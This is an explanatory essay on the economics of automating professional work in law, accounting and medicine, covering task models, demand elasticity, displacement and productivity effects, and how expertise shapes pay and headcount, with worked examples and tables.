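# Automation of Professional Work: How Tools Change Headcount, Tasks and Pay in Law, Accounting and Medicine

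## Occupations, tasks and what it means to replace a job

The automation of professional work is the use of machines and software for tasks that lawyers, accountants, doctors and other highly trained workers used to do themselves. Spreadsheets now do the arithmetic in accounts, searchable databases do much of the searching for legal precedents, and language models (AI systems that produce text) draft contracts, tax memos and clinical notes. Economists have argued for decades about whether such tools reduce the number of people in an occupation, partly because "replacing a job" can mean several things that need not happen together. Many of them therefore start by studying the tasks that make up an occupation.

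### A job as a bundle of tasks

An occupation is a category of job, such as accountant or nurse, and each worker in it performs a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor catalogues these bundles in O*NET. According to O*NET OnLine, accountants and auditors examine and interpret accounting records to prepare financial statements, give advice or evaluate statements others have prepared. O*NET OnLine's *How do they match* gives a longer list of tasks, including computing taxes, drawing up budgets and comparing them with actual costs, writing up audit findings and reporting to management. Lawyers also perform a mix of tasks, including drawing up documents, predicting how a case will end and, according to West Virginia University's *Example Career*, interviewing witnesses.

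In an invented but ordinary 40-hour week, an accountant in a small practice might spend 12 hours entering and classifying transactions, 8 preparing tax returns, 6 on budgets and reports, 6 checking records for errors and 8 talking to clients. In a study by accounting professors at Stanford and MIT, described in the Journal of Accountancy, the average user of generative AI moved about 3.5 hours a week from data entry to work such as business communication and quality assurance. If software that classifies transactions had the same effect here, the 12 hours would become 8.5, and talking and checking would grow from 14 hours to 17.5. The accountant would keep the same job and title but do a different mix of work. How far this shift can go depends on the other tasks in the job. Xie, who co-wrote the study with one other researcher, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that much of the work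 is deeply routine, but that "a non-trivial proportion of an accountant's job" depends on context and judgement.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave the task approach its standard form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. To explain why industries that bought computers also employed more college graduates, they began with what a computer does, which is carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They classed record-keeping and calculation as routine, and legal writing, medical diagnosis, persuading and managing as nonroutine. For the nonroutine tasks, they expected computers to make workers more productive.

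The argument has a compact algebraic form. Let R be the labour that workers put into routine tasks, N their labour in nonroutine tasks, and C the computing power that firms buy. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine tasks in production. The plus sign means that a computer can stand in fully for a routine worker, so the routine wage cannot stay above the price of the computing that does the same work. The multiplication means that each kind of work makes the other more productive. Suppose β is one half and the price of computing halves. The routine wage halves as well, firms use four times as much routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour, and the nonroutine wage doubles. Some routine workers switch to nonroutine tasks, and computers do the growing volume of routine work.

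This favourable result depends on how much more buyers purchase when prices fall. In the economy-wide version of the model, the price of output never falls, however much firms produce. When Autor and colleagues turn to single industries, they let prices fall but assume that sales grow more than in proportion to the fall in price. If sales grow by less than that, the industry needs less nonroutine labour too.

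To test the idea, they used ratings by Labor Department examiners, who had observed workplaces and scored more than 12,000 detailed occupations. They matched the ratings to census and survey records for 1960 to 1998 and ranked jobs on a percentile scale fixed in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rank of American jobs rose by 6.8 points for nonroutine analytic work and by 11.5 for interactive work such as managing, and fell by 8.7 for routine mental work. The ratings were coarse and had limited coverage of service jobs. Still, almost half of the estimated effect on demand for graduates came from changes inside occupations whose names had stayed the same. This matters for the professions because a count of job titles would miss those changes.

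The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks has held up less well than the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks. The distinction assumed that a programmer has to write the rules a computer follows, but modern AI learns from examples. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think it likely that AI will automate many core roles in coding, translation and medical diagnosis. Medical diagnosis was one of the 2003 examples of work that computers would support.

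### Automation, augmentation and exposure

Task automation means that a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means that a tool makes a worker faster or better at a task the worker still does. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, an electric cable stripper augments an electrician's work, while a robot that installs the cabling automates it. Software that classifies transactions can do both in the same office. It automates data entry and, if it delivers clean records sooner, augments the accountant's advisory work.

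The line between augmenting and automating a task is harder to draw with a chatbot, and published figures for "augmenting" use need care. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes data on how people use it, and researchers sort the interactions into types. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classes 78.7 per cent of these interactions as augmentation and 21.3 per cent as automation. Its augmentation figure includes feedback loops, in which a person sends the output back for another attempt, and these make up 32.5 per cent of all interactions. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) classes feedback loops as automation, which would raise the automation share in the first count to about 54 per cent. Both classifications are reasonable, because feedback loops include people who paste in an error message and wait, who are hardly doing the task any more, as well as people who rethink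 the instructions each time, who probably still are.

Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, so it combines automation and augmentation. The estimate depends heavily on method. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known example. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed 702 US occupations as wholes and arrived at a figure of 47 per cent at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed the separate tasks within jobs and found 9 to 14 per cent at high risk across OECD countries.

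Newer scores also rely on guesses. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) bases its scores on how often people bring a task to Claude. It assumes that AI tools could complete 80 per cent of the work in the most requested tasks and 5 per cent in tasks that no query involves, which make up 85 per cent of the total.

Exposure measures do not establish whether a firm will adopt a tool, give it a particular task or dismiss anyone (*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, 2026). Autor (2026), in a set of lecture slides titled *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls exposure "not a sufficient statistic". A high score could describe ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for drivers' expertise but not the drivers, or accounting, where it removed supporting tasks but not the need for expertise. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) reserves a separate term, displacement,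 for the net fall in demand for labour after all the effects have combined.

### Five outcomes behind one phrase

Tools can also affect different groups of workers in different ways. A tool can change a profession's headcount, meaning the number of people who work in it. It can also change headcount in support occupations, such as paralegal, bookkeeping clerk or medical transcriptionist, which serve a profession without requiring its licence. It can change professionals' hours or pay. It can also change the number of openings for beginners, which later affects all of these, because today's beginners will be the experienced professionals in ten years.

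Suppose an accounting firm has ten accountants and six bookkeeping clerks, and takes on two graduates a year who begin with data entry. It buys software that does the data entry, cuts its fees, and gains clients. Three years later it has twelve accountants, because it hired experienced people from elsewhere, and two clerks. It no longer recruits graduates. The accountants work slightly longer weeks, since more clients mean more meetings, and earn the same as before. The software did not replace the firm's existing accountants, but it may have replaced the graduates the firm would otherwise have hired.

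The firm is hypothetical, but economists take each of these splits seriously. Pay can also fall while headcount rises. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance, an occupation that in 2024 had 161,000 certified and trainee mechanics in the United States and a median wage of $79,000. Airlines might respond to the higher productivity by hiring more mechanics, but pay would fall because airlines would no longer need the scarce skill they had been paying for. Autor asks whether beginners can acquire judgement without the "sweat equity of grunt work" that AI increasingly does for them. If employers want experience but AI does the work that used to provide it, newcomers have no obvious way into the occupation.

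### The claim and its rival

The best-known argument that occupations survive the automation of some of their tasks comes from Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*. Its central proposition is that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it." Most work needs several inputs at once, and a gain in one does not remove the need for the others. Autor illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a service has five steps and each goes right 80 per cent of the time, the whole succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, and raising one step to 90 per cent adds only about 4 percentage points. If machines make the other four steps perfect, the same improvement in the last step,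 done by a person, adds 10 points, so that person becomes more valuable even if their skill has not changed.

Autor does not expect every worker to gain. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses when excavators arrive. New entrants can compete away a rise in pay. Buyers may not want much more of a product as it gets cheaper, which is why households in rich countries spend a shrinking share of their income on food. The professions look well placed on all of these counts. Computers take over the gathering and crunching of information and leave more time for interpreting it. Autor writes that demand for health care, law and finance has "more than kept pace" with rising output. A new doctor or lawyer needs five to ten years of higher education, so competitors cannot enter quickly in large numbers. The losses fall on support occupations such as medical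 secretaries, paralegals and research assistants. In its strongest form, the claim is that tools take over some tasks and raise the value of those that remain, and the profession survives with higher earnings.

Two parts of this argument are weaker than they seem. The claim about demand is a broad observation about several decades, and the essay doesn't estimate how buyers respond to price. Growth in high-skill employment also slowed after 2000, and Autor considered whether computers had begun to replace professionals too. He rejected that explanation because widespread replacement should have caused a surge in investment in computers and software, which had instead fallen to 3.5 per cent of US output by early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. That inference was sensible at the time, but it can't rule out replacement during an investment boom.

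Acemoglu and colleagues have since restated the claim for AI that can handle judgement as well as rules. They argue that a tool must be almost flawless to work alone, but not to assist an expert. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without making a diagnosis. They concede that AI will replace the expert in some cases. Much therefore depends on how reliable the systems become and how much unreliability clients will accept for a lower price.

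The rival view is that only habit and licensing rules keep a profession's tasks together. On this view, once machines can do enough of those tasks, software firms, less trained workers and clients themselves will divide up the rest. People who still want wills, audited accounts and diagnoses will get them without lawyers, accountants or doctors.

Which of these two claims is right depends on facts that may differ between professions. One is whether clients pay less when the work gets faster, and how much more of it they then buy. Another is whether the tool takes over the routine tasks or the expert ones. It also matters whether clients still need a trained person for the remaining work, and whether the professionals, the owners of their firms, the software companies or the clients keep the gain.

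## How lower prices change the number of workers

A tool that saves hours reduces the number of people needed to handle the same number of cases. But if clients also pay less per case, they may bring more cases, which would require more workers. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this second effect in 1865, when he observed that Britain burned more coal in total as steam engines came to need less of it for a given task. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal and accounting work to enlarge those professions in the same way. Slok is arguing by analogy, and whether the analogy fits a particular profession depends on how far the price falls and how strongly clients respond.

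### From hours saved to people employed

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out the result for a whole industry. Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each one, so that the industry produces A × L units. Let D(p) be the quantity that buyers want at price p. If the industry sells what it produces, then D(p) = A × L, and therefore

L = D(p) / A

Headcount is the quantity sold divided by output per worker. A better tool raises output per worker, which reduces headcount if sales stay the same, but it may also lower the price, which raises the quantity sold.

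To find out which pull is stronger, Bessen assumes that firms compete and that labour is their only cost. The price of a unit is then the wage divided by output per worker, p = w/A. If the wage stays the same, a 1 per cent rise in A cuts the price by 1 per cent, and buyers respond by purchasing ε per cent more, where ε is the demand elasticity. Each unit also needs 1 per cent less labour. Putting the two together,

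percentage change in L = (ε − 1) × percentage change in A

Headcount rises if ε is above 1, falls if ε is below 1, and stays the same if ε is exactly 1. Since 1/A equals p/w, headcount equals p × D(p) / w, which is clients' total spending divided by the wage. With a fixed wage, headcount therefore grows only if clients buy enough more to raise their total spending despite the lower price.

This rule is exact for small changes. For a large change with constant ε, headcount is multiplied by A^(ε − 1). Suppose a tool cuts the hours per case by 30 per cent. A lawyer who used to finish 100 cases now finishes 143, so A is 1.43, and the price falls by 30 per cent. If ε is 1.5, clients bring about 71 per cent more cases. Each case takes 0.7 times the old hours, so the firm needs about 20 per cent more lawyers (1.71 × 0.7 ≈ 1.20). If ε is 0.5, clients bring only about 20 per cent more cases, and headcount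 falls by about 16 per cent.

A 30 per cent saving is on the high side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces and 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies. Those gains apply to particular tasks, so the gain for a whole job is smaller. With A at 1.15, the two elasticities in the example give a rise or fall of about 7 per cent in the number of workers.

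This calculation holds constant the wage and everything else that affects demand, such as clients' incomes, the age of the population and the volume of new law. In practice these would change, and the wage may rise if the profession needs more people than it can quickly train. The formula gives only the tool's effect on the number of workers, so a profession can keep growing with ε well below 1, but more slowly than it would have without the tool.

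### When clients get only part of the gain

Professional firms do not always cut their fees when the work gets faster. Let φ be the pass-through, the percentage by which the price falls for each 1 per cent rise in A. Sales then rise by φε per cent instead of ε per cent, and headcount is multiplied by

A^(φε − 1)

Headcount holds steady or grows only if φε, the pass-through times the elasticity of demand, is at least 1. With the same tool and ε still at 1.5, but φ at 0.5, the price falls by 16 per cent instead of 30. Clients bring 31 per cent more cases, yet headcount falls by about 9 per cent even though demand is elastic. At this pass-through, ε would have to be 2 for the number of lawyers to hold steady.

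In the extreme case, a law firm drafts a will in 70 per cent of the time it used to take but charges the same fixed fee. Clients see no change, so no new ones come, and the firm needs 30 per cent fewer hours for the work. Unmet demand in a profession can make up for those lost hours only if people who cannot afford the service today see a lower price, or a better or quicker service.

### Cotton, steel and cars

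The best evidence for the formula comes from manufacturing, where records cover both the growth and the decline of an industry. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) follows American cotton cloth from 1810 to 1995, steel from 1860 to 1982 and motor vehicles from 1910 to 2007. He measured output in yards, tons and vehicles, then calculated consumption per person from output plus net imports, and productivity as output per hour worked by production workers.

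In cotton, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, which by itself would have wiped out almost all of the jobs. But consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour, and employment grew rapidly. In the later twentieth century productivity kept rising but consumption barely responded. Producers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In primary steel the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

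Bessen's estimates of ε follow the same course:

| Industry | ε at the start | ε at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He also checked whether prices followed productivity. For cotton, the ratio of wages to prices had a correlation of 0.98 with output per hour. For steel, the correlation was also 0.98 until 1974, when energy and materials became much more expensive. He had no comparable price for cars, so he assumed that productivity gains in that industry were fully passed on to prices.

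Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", with good reason. The model fits the data closely, but productivity rose steadily for decades, and a flexible curve will usually fit such a series. Demand in the model depends on price relative to wages, so the estimates do not cleanly separate the effect of cheaper cloth from that of richer buyers. Trade also affected employment. Bessen attributes about 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to technology combined with weak demand, but only 35 per cent of those lost after 1995, when foreign competition shrank the American clothing industry that had bought the cloth. Even with these limitations, it is unlikely that ε stayed the same throughout, because the rise and fall of employment are too large.

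### Why growth turns into decline

Employment in these industries rose and then fell, following an upside-down U. Bessen's shorter essay, also titled *Automation and jobs*, attributes this to how much unmet demand remained as prices fell. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, and cheaper cloth met a large pent-up demand. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts led them to buy only a little more cloth, for uses such as curtains. Economists had often explained the pattern by saying that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. That accounts for the decline but not for the century of growth before it, when cloth was just as much a necessity.

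The model behind this dates to 1844, when the French engineer Jules Dupuit pointed out that buyers have many uses for a good and value each one differently. They buy for every use worth more to them than the price. When the price is high, they buy only for the most valuable uses, so a cut adds many new ones. Once the price is low, further cuts add few because they already buy for most uses.

Suppose people in a region have 1,000 matters a year for which they might hire a lawyer, and the value of hiring one is spread evenly across those matters from $0 to $10,000. A lawyer costs $100,000 a year, and the price of a matter is that sum divided by the number of matters a lawyer completes in a year. At any price p, the elasticity of demand, ε, is p / (10,000 − p).

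| Matters per lawyer | Price | Matters bought | ε at that price | Lawyers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | $8,000 | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | $5,000 | 500 | 1 | 25 |
| 50 | $2,000 | 800 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 900 | 0.11 | 9 |

As productivity rises, the region first employs more lawyers and then fewer, even though nobody's tastes change. Employment peaks at a price of $5,000, where ε equals 1. Bessen proves that such a peak exists if the values follow any of several common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal. He used the lognormal for the three industries.

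An industry's history is a poor guide to its future if prices are about to fall a long way. In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and productivity growth determines how fast. When demand is elastic, faster productivity growth adds jobs faster, but it also brings forward the point where demand stops being elastic and jobs start to fall. Bessen limits his own forecast to ten or twenty years because demand for financial, health and other services might be highly elastic now but become sated if AI cuts costs quickly.

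Bessen tested the idea on services once, using surveys from 1984 to 2007. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to satiation than demand for most services, computers should have harmed factory employment more. He found that computer use went with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and with job growth about 1 per cent a year faster outside it. When he allowed for permanent differences between industries, both effects were negative, but the gap between them remained. The test supports the claim that demand matters, but gives little support to the hope that services are safe from job losses.

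### Displacement and productivity effects

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) divide the effect of automation in another way, which economists now use widely. They start from the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, which equals value added (roughly, what an industry earns after paying its suppliers) multiplied by labour's share of it. When a machine takes over a task, labour's share falls (the displacement effect). The machine also does the task more cheaply, so value added grows and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Labour demand rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

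In Bessen's formula the displacement effect corresponds roughly to the −1 and the productivity effect to ε, or to φε when clients get only part of the gain. The match is only rough because the formula treats the tool as free, while a machine that takes over a task has to be paid for. That cost can turn a rise in headcount into a fall. Suppose again that a tool saves 30 per cent of the hours and that labour was the only cost, but that the licence costs 25 per cent of the old labour bill. The cost of a case then falls by only 5 per cent. With ε at 1.5, clients bring 8 per cent more cases and headcount falls by about 24 per cent. If the tool had been free, headcount would have risen by 20 per cent.

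Acemoglu and Restrepo call tools like this "so-so technologies", and give the example of automated customer service, which displaced human agents but probably saved little because the service was poor. They argue that a mediocre tool threatens jobs more than a brilliant one because it removes the work without making the product much cheaper. Bessen objects that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so the size of the productivity gain cannot be the whole explanation. The objection is sound, but the two accounts are compatible, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's concerns how much cheaper the service becomes for each hour saved, while Bessen's concerns how buyers respond.

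Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced labour demand across the United States by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks for people, such as programming and maintaining equipment, added 0.47 per cent a year. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks added only 0.35 per cent. Productivity growth, which had driven most of the earlier increase in wages and jobs, also slowed. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from falls in labour's share of each industry's income that changes in wages and capital costs could not explain, rather than observing it directly, so anything else that weakened labour's share would also count as automation. The figures are also for the wage bill, which combines pay and headcount.

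Both accounts assume that more business means more work for people, which need not be true if AI can also fill the new positions. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* states that the Jevons paradox predicts growth in an occupation only if demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the worker. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire either people or AI workers. When ε is 1.5, a value at which Bessen's formula would predict more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more because of reduced hiring than dismissals. When ε is 4, it rises by 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. Other assumptions would change these numbers, but whenever machines can fill some of the new jobs, an elasticity of 1 is no longer enough to protect headcount.

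### What the elasticity might be for law, accounting and medicine

Medicine has the best estimates, because insurance plans vary what patients pay for the same care. Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017), in *Health care demand elasticities by type of service*, used 171 million person-months of American records from 73 employers between 2008 and 2014. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment often pay a smaller share of the next bill, which makes it hard to tell whether low prices cause heavy use or the reverse. To separate the two, they used the average share paid by everyone in the same plan in the same month, and estimated an overall elasticity of 0.44. In Japan, *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care* used an increase in the share of the bill that older patients pay to estimate elasticities of 0.14 to 0.18 for physician visits. *Empirical Models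 of Demand for Out-Patient Physician Services*, a review of earlier work, found values from below 0.10 to above 1, with stronger responses among people on lower incomes and where patients had alternatives.

Most of these figures are well below 1. At 0.44 and with full pass-through, the tool in the worked example would cut the number of doctors by about 18 per cent. That prediction is shaky because the studies measure how patients react to their own share of the bill, and a doctor who works faster may save money for a hospital or an insurer without changing that share. The formula also leaves out unmet demand. Where patients wait weeks for an appointment, a faster doctor can see more of them at the same price.

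Estimates for law are much worse. Textbooks give a short-run price elasticity of demand of about 0.4, based on mid-twentieth-century consumer spending. Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, used attorneys' fees in 17 American metropolitan areas to estimate elasticities for individual firms, not for the whole market. A firm that cuts its fees takes clients from its rivals, so its elasticity can be high even if the public buys no more legal services in total.

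The market as a whole may respond to lower fees more than lawyers expect. Mabry, in *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services*, argued that this is because much legal work is adversarial. If lower fees lead more people to sue, the people they sue also need lawyers, including some who would not have responded to the lower fees themselves. He called this a ratchet effect and did not try to measure it.

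Historical trends don't show how much demand for legal services responds to price, either. Legal services grew from 0.53 to 1.15 per cent of American private employment between 1970 and 1990, while pay in the industry almost doubled relative to the rest of the private sector. Reshef and Slattery (2024), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, argue that new federal laws and regulations caused both increases. Simply comparing prices with quantities over those years would wrongly suggest that people buy more legal services when prices rise.

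Econometric estimates of how demand for accounting responds to price are hard to find. The widest set of figures that includes accounting comes from OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026). Richmond asked a language model to guess, for more than 900 occupations, how much more output people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10 per cent. The prompt told the model to keep its answer closer to zero where licensing, legal mandates or insurance payments fix the quantity, so low values for the professions would partly reflect the instructions. Richmond describes the results as largely consistent with published research, but the model's values for teachers run from 0.3 to 0.45, against 0.72 in a study of Wisconsin teachers. Richmond also warns that the results are no substitute for causal evidence.

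A single estimate of how demand responds to price would probably mislead for any of these professions. Some people go without a lawyer in a divorce or a dispute with a landlord because of the cost, and on Bessen's account they are the buyers most likely to respond to a lower price. A company that must by law have its accounts audited once a year will not buy a second audit because the first got cheaper. Angelo asks of Slok's forecast how much of the demand for legal memos and financial models was already being met. Nearly all the demand for required audits is already met, so software that speeds up auditing will reduce auditors' hours unless they find more to do with the time.

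## Why pay and headcount can move in opposite directions

The demand formula holds pay fixed and treats all workers as interchangeable, so it can't explain what happened to two kinds of American clerk after computers took over much of their work. In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks examined stock, kept records and computed prices. Both jobs involved many routine tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, used census data to track both jobs to 2018, adjusting pay for inflation.

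| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their pay rose by 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent while their pay fell by 13 per cent. In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more.

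Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of computers on pay and headcount depended on which tasks the computers took over. If computers had only reduced the amount of work, pay and headcount should have fallen together. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping, which had been the harder part of their job, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

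### Who can do the tasks that remain

A task is expert if it needs more training than the occupation's average task, and inexpert if it needs less. The same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* gives the example of proofreading, which is inexpert for a professor and expert for an editorial assistant.

The model in *Expertise* ranks every task by the expertise it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and places each worker at a level e on the same scale. A worker can do any task at or below e and none above it. An occupation combines a range of tasks, from generic ones that almost any adult can do, such as greeting customers, up to its hardest task, at level h. Each worker in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines do not. Machines take over the easier non-generic tasks first and move upwards, and m marks the level they have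 reached. A worker can then enter the occupation if

h ≤ max(e, m)

In words, either the worker or the machine must be able to do the hardest task.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, ten at each skill level from 1 to 10, and a job combines tasks at levels 2, 4 and 7. Only the 40 people at levels 7 to 10 can do it. If a machine takes over the level-7 task, everyone from level 4 upwards qualifies and the pool grows to 70. Newcomers enter and pay falls, because the job no longer needs a scarce skill. If the machine takes over the level-2 task instead, the pool stays at 40, but each person gets more done in a day. As long as buyers want a lot more of the service when it gets cheaper, each person's work becomes more valuable, and nobody else is qualified to enter and push pay back down.

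In the full model, pay in an occupation rises as m approaches h, drops suddenly when machines take over the last expert task, and then rises again along with pay in all other generic work. Headcount stays flat while m is below h, jumps when the barrier disappears, and then falls slowly as people move to jobs that opened up more recently.

In the formal model, removing inexpert tasks doesn't shrink the pool of qualified workers, since anyone who could do the hardest task before can still do it. Autor and Thompson usually describe the result differently, writing that removing these tasks raises the expertise required and shrinks the pool. In the model, headcount falls only relative to occupations that have opened up to more workers. An absolute fall in the number of accounting clerks needs another explanation. Perhaps some clerks had never been good at problem-solving and kept their jobs by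 doing the simple entries for everyone else. This is plausible for a 1980 accounts office, but it breaks the model's assumption that each worker does every task.

### The number of tasks

A job can also gain or lose tasks without becoming harder or easier on average. Autor and Thompson treat this as a shift in demand. When an occupation gains tasks, employers want more people and pay them more, and the reverse happens when it loses tasks. A change in the expertise a job requires works like a shift in supply, because it changes how many people can do the job.

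| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Harder on average | Rises | Falls |
| Easier on average | Falls | Rises |
| More of them | Rises | Rises |
| Fewer of them | Falls | Falls |

Automation always removes tasks, so two of these rows apply to an occupation at once. Removing inexpert tasks reduces headcount through both effects, but one effect raises pay and the other lowers it. If the tasks removed are expert ones, both effects lower pay, while one raises headcount and the other reduces it. The net result depends on the size of each effect, which Autor and Thompson set out to estimate.

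### Measuring expertise with a word list

Autor and Thompson measured the expertise a task needs by the vocabulary used to describe it, because asking people to rate each task would build their opinions into the result. People who often discuss something coin short, precise words for it, so work that needs training tends to need unusual words to describe it. Autor and Thompson looked for words that are rare in general reading and appear in predictable contexts. "Elasticity" qualifies because it is uncommon and a reader who sees it can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it doesn't qualify because it could appear in a novel, a legal judgment or a medical textbook.

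The scores come from a frequency guide based on 60,000 samples of American school and college reading. On its scale "color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5, which means "luminance" is almost a thousand times less common. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rare words count as expert. They also adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know, because "mop" would otherwise count as a specialist term. A task's score is the average of its words, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks. Occupation scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations are spread. Proofreaders, at the 25th percentile, score about 1.3 standard deviations below electricians, at the 75th.

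Autor and Thompson's "Expertise" identifies the tasks that 303 occupations lost and gained by comparing the Labor Department's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 edition of its successor, O*NET. The two describe the same work in different words, so a language model turned each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A 1977 task counted as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018, and as removed if it didn't. A 2018 task with no match in 1977 counted as added. Autor and Thompson set the cut-off by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computers. Proofreaders lost inexpert tasks, such as placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board. Dispatchers lost expert ones, such as rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

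Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure of expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and about 31 per cent more in 2018, and a substantial gap remains after allowing for workers' education. But individual scores can be odd. The published version of Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* includes examples in which sticking inspection labels on cars scores well above average and managing in-house communication courses scores far below it. Among managers and executives, higher scores go with lower pay, apparently because descriptions of their work use vague everyday words such as "prepare plans". Much of a senior lawyer's or accountant's work is also planning, advising and deciding, so the same problem may affect the professions.

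### How large the effects are

Autor and Thompson related each occupation's change in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 to its change in expertise and in number of tasks. A rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with about 18 per cent higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent lower employment. Ten per cent more tasks went with about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent higher employment. These are changes over a decade, compared with other occupations in the same broad group.

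On these estimates, if an occupation lost a tenth of its tasks in a decade, all of them inexpert, and its average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, employment would fall by about 18 per cent, because both changes reduce it. Pay would also fall slightly, because losing tasks would lower it more than the added expertise would raise it. Pay would rise only if expertise rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the lost tasks were expert ones instead, headcount would grow only if expertise fell by nearly three tenths of a standard deviation. Pay and headcount therefore move in opposite directions only when the removed tasks are much more or much less expert than the ones that stay. The calculation is rough because the estimated effect of losing tasks on pay is imprecise, but the two clerical jobs look like unusually clear cases.

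Changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth. That is enough to show a tendency across hundreds of occupations, but not to forecast pay or employment in any one of them.

Changes in pay may also cause occupations to gain or lose tasks. To account for this possibility, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if machines had removed every routine task it had in 1977. Routine tasks fell from about half of all tasks in 1977 to about a third in 2018. Removing them all would have raised expertise in some occupations and lowered it in others. In Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides, also titled *Expertise*, expertise would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by about two for payroll clerks, although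 the two jobs paid much the same in 1980.

As they expected, pay grew faster where removing routine tasks would raise expertise and more slowly where it would lower it. Employment showed no relationship with the change in expertise in the full sample. A strong one appeared only after they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators and three groups of machine operators. They excluded these because the model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and machines and foreign competition had taken nearly all the work in these four. The exclusion makes sense as a test of the model, but it means the headcount prediction holds only for jobs that automation leaves partly intact.

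### Other explanations for the clerks

The model's most important assumption is that demand is elastic, so that an occupation whose productivity rises receives a larger share of total spending. Without it, a tool that speeds up a job could lower pay even if it automated only inexpert tasks. Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for medical care are well below 1, so the assumption is doubtful for medicine at least.

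Autor and Thompson concede that saturated demand could also explain the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Businesses need their accounts kept only once, so when software made the work faster, they may have needed fewer people. The usual reply is that falling demand should have lowered clerks' pay, which instead rose. But average pay can rise without any individual raises if employers let the least skilled clerks go first. Autor and Thompson examined how much of the pay effect came from changes in who does the job and how much from changes in what the job pays, but could not separate the two with confidence.

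The expertise model explains what happened to inventory clerks clearly better than rising demand alone. The rise of online retail would explain the growth in their numbers, since Amazon became the second-largest private employer in the United States in this period and its warehouses need people to count, stock and move goods. But growth in demand should also have pushed pay up, and pay fell.

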